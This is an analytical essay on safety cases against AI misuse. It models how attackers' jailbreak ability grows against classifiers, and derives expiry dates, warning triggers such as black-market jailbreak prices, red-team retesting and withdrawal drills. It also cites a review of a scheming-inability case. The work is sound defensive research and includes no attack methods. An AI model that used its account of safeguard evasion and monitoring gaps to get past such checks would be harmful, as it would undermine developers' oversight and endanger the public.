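For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work of recovering a key fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million, or 26 bits. At the rates Lenstra and Verheul assume for RSA, attackers gain about 1.43 bits a year, so they would have needed about 18 years to gain that much. Attacks on larger HAWK keys remain impractical, and nobody was using the scheme yet. But restoring the original security would have meant doubling the key size, which would have removed much of the scheme's appeal. Its designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026).

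The break was sudden, but there had been some warning. Earlier researchers had proved that an attack would be possible if someone could efficiently find a certain symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK. Whether anyone could was still an open question when Mythos found such a symmetry. A safety case for an AI model could list similar open questions, such as whether an attacker could exploit a known weakness in a classifier that nobody has exploited yet.

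Anthropic also reports that within a year, language models went from failing to break the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed. A forecast can therefore go wrong because an attacker jumps ahead of the trend or because the trend becomes steeper.

### From growth rates to an expiry date

The same reasoning can give a safety case a validity period, which is how long it holds before growing attack pressure carries risk past its limit. Let risk grow at a net rate

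g = growth in attempts + growth in attacker productivity − growth in evasion cost

Attempts are the serious tries at causing harm each year. Productivity is what an attacker achieves per hour with the tools available at the time. Evasion cost here means the hours that an attacker with fixed skills and tools would need. If each rate is steady, risk after t months is the current risk times e^(gt), and it reaches the limit after

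validity period = ln(limit / current risk) / g

A quantity that doubles every T months grows at a rate of ln 2/T per month. Suppose the limit is three times the current risk, attempts and productivity each double every six months, and the safeguards don't change. The net rate is 2 × 0.1155 = 0.231 per month, and the safety case is valid for ln 3/0.231 = 4.8 months. If the developer improves its safeguards so that evasion cost also doubles every six months, the net rate halves and the period becomes 9.5 months.

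| What doubles, and how often | Valid for, with limit at 3 times current risk | Valid for, with limit at 10 times current risk |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts and productivity, every 6 months | 4.8 months | 10.0 months |
| Attempts every 12 months, productivity every 6 | 6.3 months | 13.3 months |
| Attempts, productivity and evasion cost, every 6 months | 9.5 months | 19.9 months |
| Attempts and productivity every 6 months, evasion cost every 3 | No expiry from growth | No expiry from growth |

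The growth rates in the table are invented, but they show how little time a wider margin adds. If a developer cuts its current risk to less than a third, so that the limit is ten times that risk instead of three times, it takes only about twice as long to reach the limit. Steady growth eventually uses up any fixed margin unless the net growth rate falls to zero or below.

Safeguards can improve faster than attackers do. AISI measured a 40-fold rise in the effort needed to evade safeguards between two models six months apart. At that rate, the effort would double about every five weeks, faster than any attacker in the table improves. But that figure is very uncertain, and the safeguards on a single deployed model improve only when its developer updates them.

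The formula assumes that an attacker's chance of success is inversely proportional to the time evasion takes, so doubling the time halves the chance. The invented case from the discussion of AISI's example shows how rough this assumption is. In that case, evasion takes four days per request, the safeguarded assistant adds 20 expected deaths a year, and the limit is 30. If better tools cut evasion to two days, the formula predicts 40 added deaths a year, but the full calculation gives 47. If better safeguards raise evasion to eight days, the formula predicts 10, but the full calculation gives 2. The formula therefore understates how much the expected deaths change when evasion gets faster or slower.

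If attempts and productivity both double every six months, the simple formula gives 1.8 months before the invented case exceeds its limit, while the full calculation gives 1.4 months. A developer with an uplift model should therefore put the growth rates into it and keep the formula as a quick check.

### When a jailbreak attracts more attackers

The number of attempts can also rise suddenly. In the simulation by Clymer and colleagues, a universal jailbreak appears, the number of attempts stays the same, and risk crosses the limit three months later. Suppose instead that news of the jailbreak triples the number of attempts. If risk rises linearly, and now rises three times as fast, it reaches the limit in one month. The developer has allowed itself a month to respond, so it has no margin for delay.

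This bound is pessimistic because of when the pseudo-code from Clymer and colleagues counts harm. It counts the harm from an attempt on the day the attempt ends, and by their definition every attempt lasts more than two weeks. People who start because they heard about the jailbreak therefore add nothing to the risk for two weeks, and only the quickest of them add anything in the rest of the first month. The early rise in risk comes from people who had started before they could hear about the jailbreak, so the news can't triple their number.

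In the hypothetical case, a rush of new attackers would not make uplift pass the limit any sooner. Uplift passes it after about four days, or 34 if only six-month attempts count, and nobody who started on the day of the jailbreak would have finished by then. If the developer did nothing, the newcomers would eventually triple the number of attempts and raise deaths from 200 a year to 600, but a fix within a month would prevent most of that.

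The true warning time in the published simulation is therefore probably between one and three months. It would be shorter if some attempts could succeed within days, because new attackers would then add to the harm almost immediately. A developer could rerun the simulation with a burst of new attempts after the jailbreak instead of choosing a number from this range, which would take only a small change to the program.

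### Safety cases that change with the evidence

In 2024 Buhl and colleagues wrote that several questions still needed research, including when and how to update a safety case after deployment. The same year, Cârlan and colleagues proposed an answer called a dynamic safety case. As *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* describes it, a partly automated system ties the safety case's claims to live measurements, so that the developer can revise the argument as the evidence changes.

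The measurements are called safety performance indicators, a term from a standard for self-driving vehicles. Each belongs to one claim and has a threshold. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) explains that the claim no longer holds if its indicator crosses the threshold. Leading indicators give early warning, as when a car's cameras begin to misread the road. Lagging indicators count what has already gone wrong, such as accidents per year. When the risk is that someone will use AI to kill many people, lagging indicators are almost useless, because the developer would be waiting for the disaster the safety case is supposed to prevent.

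*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* offers a template for systems that keep changing. Its top claim is that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U", and the evidence includes regression tests and a comparison with the previous version. These would catch an update that accidentally weakened a safeguard, but attackers also improve between updates. A developer could release ten versions, each as robust as the last against the same attacks, and the tenth could still be much less safe than the first was when it was released. The template also calls for continuous measurements with alert thresholds, which could catch this decline if some of them tracked attackers' capabilities.

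A dynamic safety case therefore needs to be updated as time passes, as well as when listed events occur. The paper on subjective logic suggests one way to do this, which is to give evidence less weight as it ages. For example, if a red team needed 40 hours to find a universal jailbreak in January, and attackers' productivity doubles every six months, then without a new test the developer should count the result as 28 hours in April and 20 in July.

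*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reviews Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. DeepMind applied the argument to immediate successors within four months. The outside reviewers call this limit informal and say it isn't tied to anything measurable. They also point out that DeepMind would spend those months trying to add abilities, such as better planning, that could make the argument false. They want developers to justify how long a case is valid and state what would end it sooner, because otherwise even a good case "degrades silently". The review is about a model that might misbehave by itself, but the advice applies at least as well to misuse, where attackers are also trying to make the argument false.

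### Setting the date and repeating the tests

A safety case should expire before its validity period ends, so that the developer has time to act. If the validity period is 4.8 months and the developer needs one month to respond, the case should expire after 3.8 months unless new tests extend it. With a threefold margin, a yearly review, the minimum Anthropic promised in 2025, would be frequent enough only if net risk took at least about 7.6 months to double. At exactly that rate, the developer would still have no time to respond.

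The tests that extend the date have to be comparable with the earlier ones. If the first red team had 1,000 hours, the next should have 1,000 hours too, with the same requests and the same access to the system. But it should use the best tools available at the time, including any new models that help with jailbreaking. The change in the hours needed then reflects improvements in both the safeguards and the attackers' tools. If finding a jailbreak took 40 hours in January and still takes 40 in July, the safeguards have kept pace with the tools, and the remaining growth comes only from the number of attempts.

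A developer that wants to know the two rates separately can also have part of the team use January's tools. Adding productivity growth to a result that already includes it would count the attackers' progress twice.

Measuring how long red-teamers take to find a jailbreak is difficult when jailbreaks are rare, because one lucky find can completely change the result. For tests of rapid patching, Clymer and colleagues suggest that when someone finds a jailbreak, the developer make several variations of it and give each to a different red-teamer. This produces several measurements from one discovery, but all for the same kind of attack.

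Clymer and colleagues also recommend extrapolating more cautiously if the developer tests periodically rather than continuously. The developer can use the growth rates to decide how much caution to add. If net risk doubles every three months and the next test is three months away, the developer should plan for twice the risk it measures now.

### Warning signs with set triggers

An expiry date protects against the growth in attackers' strength that a developer expects, but the developer also needs to detect faster growth and decide beforehand how to respond. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes pairs of thresholds. A key risk indicator measures something that makes harm more likely, and a key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach a matching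 one. The developer sets the tolerable risk and one of the two thresholds, then uses a model of the risk to derive the other.

Campos and colleagues' main example of a risk indicator is a model's score on particular tasks, but attack pressure would fit the same scheme. Under the proportional rule, if evasion has to take 40 hours when there are 10 serious attempts a year, it has to take 80 hours when there are 20 attempts.

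Developers have been vague about such triggers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company's framework a score of 23 percent for how it monitors whether its safeguards keep working. The company says it may update its safety cases if monitoring after release makes this necessary, but it doesn't specify which findings would require an update.

A safety case against misuse might include triggers like these. The thresholds are invented, except for $30,000, which is the most a novice can spend in the example by Clymer and colleagues.

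| Warning sign | What it tells the developer | Trigger | Planned action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours to find a universal jailbreak in an equal-effort test | Whether safeguards are keeping up with tools | A fall of one third | Strengthen safeguards and recalculate the expiry date |
| Suspected serious attempts per month | Whether attempts are growing | 50% above the assumed number for two months | Put the new number into the risk estimate |
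| Price of a working jailbreak on the black market | Whether novices can buy their way in | Below $30,000 | Buy it, block it and test for variants |
| A new public model or tool that helps with jailbreaking | Whether productivity is about to jump | Release | Repeat the red-team test with it |
| A rival fixes or withdraws a weakly protected model | Whether attackers may be about to return | Announcement | Check the number of attempts weekly |

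The price trigger is similar to one in Clymer and colleagues' work, where the developer buys jailbreaks on the black market whenever the price falls below what a novice might conceivably pay. The second row is the hardest to measure, because someone planning an attack tries to look like a student or a researcher. A better classifier will also find more suspects even if the number of attackers hasn't changed. Running the old classifier on a sample of the new traffic would help separate better detection from a real increase in attackers.

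Triggers can also become outdated. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* objects to turning safety arguments into hard standards, because the strength of a safety case is that it adapts to its setting. It also cites an old complaint from safety engineering about "shelf-ware", safety cases that companies file away once the system is in use. Fixed numbers are still useful because a company under commercial pressure can find reasons to dismiss a bad sign. The developer can allow for the objection by reviewing the triggers whenever the safety case expires, but not during an incident.

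### Rehearsing a withdrawal

Every version of the argument relies on the developer being able to restrict or withdraw the model in time. Clymer and colleagues recommend drills before release, so that staff know they can meet the planned response time. In June 2026, Anthropic cut off all users of Claude Fable 5 within about five hours of the government's order, which shows that switching off a model can be quick. But the government had already made the decision, whereas a company acting without an order first has to notice the jailbreak, agree that it is serious and accept the loss of business.

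A realistic drill would test those steps as well. The developer could have a red-teamer use a new jailbreak on the live system, with harmless stand-ins for dangerous requests, without telling the staff who monitor it. The response time in the safety case should be the time from the jailbreak's first use to a working fix. If the drill takes seven weeks, a safety case that assumes one month is wrong, even if its other evidence is good.

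Customers also need a substitute while the model is withdrawn. A hospital that uses the model to summarise patient notes will press for its early return if it has no alternative. The developer can more easily leave the model switched off if it keeps a weaker one ready.

### An allowance for sudden breaks

No plausible margin covers a jump like the one HAWK suffered. If a jailbreak makes the safeguards useless overnight, it hardly matters whether the risk was a third or a tenth of the limit the day before. The expected harm from such breaks is the product of how often they happen, how many days each lasts and how much harm the unprotected model does per day. The developer can set aside part of its limit for this harm.

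In the invented case, the assistant leads to 200 deaths a year without safeguards and 40 with them, so each month without safeguards adds 160/12, or about 13. One month a year without them would raise the uplift from 20 to 33, above the limit of 30. If the developer cut that time to two weeks, the uplift would be 27. A faster response therefore protects more against sudden breaks than a somewhat stronger classifier does.

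Setting aside part of the limit shortens the validity period. Suppose again that the limit is three times the current risk and that attempts and productivity each double every six months. If the developer reserves a third of the limit for sudden breaks, the rest is twice the current risk, and steady growth reaches that level in three months instead of 4.8. Subtracting a month for the response leaves two months until the next test.

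The frequency of breaks is the least certain of these numbers. In February 2026, Anthropic reported six months without a public universal jailbreak. If such jailbreaks appear at random at a steady rate, that record is still compatible with as many as six a year (the upper end of a 95 percent range). A developer with a short record of success should therefore assume a fairly high frequency.

Shah and colleagues assume that general AI capabilities will not make large, sudden jumps as long as computing power and research effort grow gradually. Even if they are right, attacks can still improve suddenly, as the one on HAWK did, because gradual progress in a model can produce a sudden result when a problem has a single hidden solution.

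Relying on more than one idea also protects against such jumps. The attack on HAWK doesn't affect the other candidates in the NIST competition, which can still become standards. Similarly, safeguards that work in different ways, such as a classifier and an identity check, are less likely to fail at the same time.

### Are the growth rates just guesses?

Nobody has good data on how fast attacks on AI models are growing. Lenstra and Verheul had about 25 years of data on progress in factoring and even longer records of progress in hardware, while the evidence on jailbreaks covers a few years and comes from a changing set of testers. The number of people who seriously attempt mass harm is probably too small to show a reliable trend.

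A safety case that leaves out growth in attackers' strength is also making a guess, because it assumes the growth rate is zero. Lenstra and Verheul dealt with disagreement by stating every assumption and letting readers substitute their own. If safeguards don't change, a threefold margin lasts 4.8 months when attempts and productivity each double every six months, 7.1 months when they double every nine months, and 9.5 months when they double every year. Two experts who disagree about which of these doubling times is right can still agree that a two-year-old test is no longer good evidence.

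Precise results from rough inputs can mislead. Lenstra and Verheul admitted that printing a key length of 1,537 bits suggested more precision than they had. Likewise, a validity period of 4.8 months should be read as "retest within a few months". Clymer and colleagues call their own uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, but still consider it better than no model.

### The cost of too much caution

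Adding a few extra bits to a cryptographic key as a precaution barely slows a computer down, but more cautious AI safeguards block more harmless requests, as programmers found when Fable 5 returned with a stricter classifier. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations can end up "crying wolf" and burden companies for no reason.

Cautious estimates also compound, because they are multiplied together to estimate risk. If a developer doubles each of its estimates of attempts, damage, productivity and the chance of success to be safe, its risk estimate will be 16 times too high, and it may withhold a useful model whose risk is well within the limit. It would do better to use its best estimate for each quantity and add one openly stated margin at the end.

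The growth model also lets a developer be cautious by setting an early expiry date instead of a stricter threshold. An early expiry date requires another round of tests, which costs money but doesn't block anyone's work. The safeguards have to become stricter only if the tests show that attackers have become stronger. A developer that tests often can therefore run its model with a smaller safety margin than it would need if it tested once a year.

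A developer can also reduce risk without changing the AI model. Clymer and colleagues note that society can become more resilient, for example by using AI to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers exploit them. In the uplift model, this lowers either the chance that an attempt succeeds or the damage it does, and it doesn't inconvenience users.

### Attackers who go elsewhere

The number of attempts on a well-protected model may fall because attackers have moved to a rival's model, as Zhipu's staff did when they gave up on Fable. In the growth model, the growth rate for attempts would then be negative and the safety case would last longer. The developer can reasonably count this decline if it has measured it.

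But the benefit depends on another company's weak safeguards. Suppose half of a model's attackers have left for a rival, and they all come back when the rival fixes its safeguards. Attempts on the model then double. If attempts and productivity each otherwise double every six months, the return uses up three months of a 4.8-month validity period in a day. The safety case should therefore name the rival products it relies on and treat a change in any of them as a trigger.

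### When open-weight models catch up

A developer might also argue that its safeguards will matter less over time. Once anyone can download an equally capable open-weight model (one whose developer has published its trained parameters), an attacker gains nothing new by jailbreaking the protected model, and the uplift falls toward zero. This argument is legitimate if the limit applies to uplift, and it could justify relaxing safeguards that no longer prevent anything.

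A strong open-weight model can also help attackers find jailbreaks, so its release can raise their productivity against a protected model that is still more capable. A rise in the risk without the assistant doesn't by itself reduce the uplift. If the number of attempts doubles in the invented case, the yearly toll rises from 20 to 40 without the assistant and from 40 to 80 with it, so the uplift doubles from 20 to 40. Open-weight models reduce the uplift only if they close the gap between the two tolls faster than new attackers widen it.

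The developer should also use the open-weight models available on the day of the assessment as its baseline, not models it expects to be released later. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* requires anyone who claims that a system is no worse than another to justify the choice of comparison. This matters because the baseline changes over time, as it does on Anthropic's severity scale for jailbreaks. If a safety case reports the total expected harm alongside the uplift, readers can see whether the uplift fell because attackers became less dangerous or because they found equally good help elsewhere.
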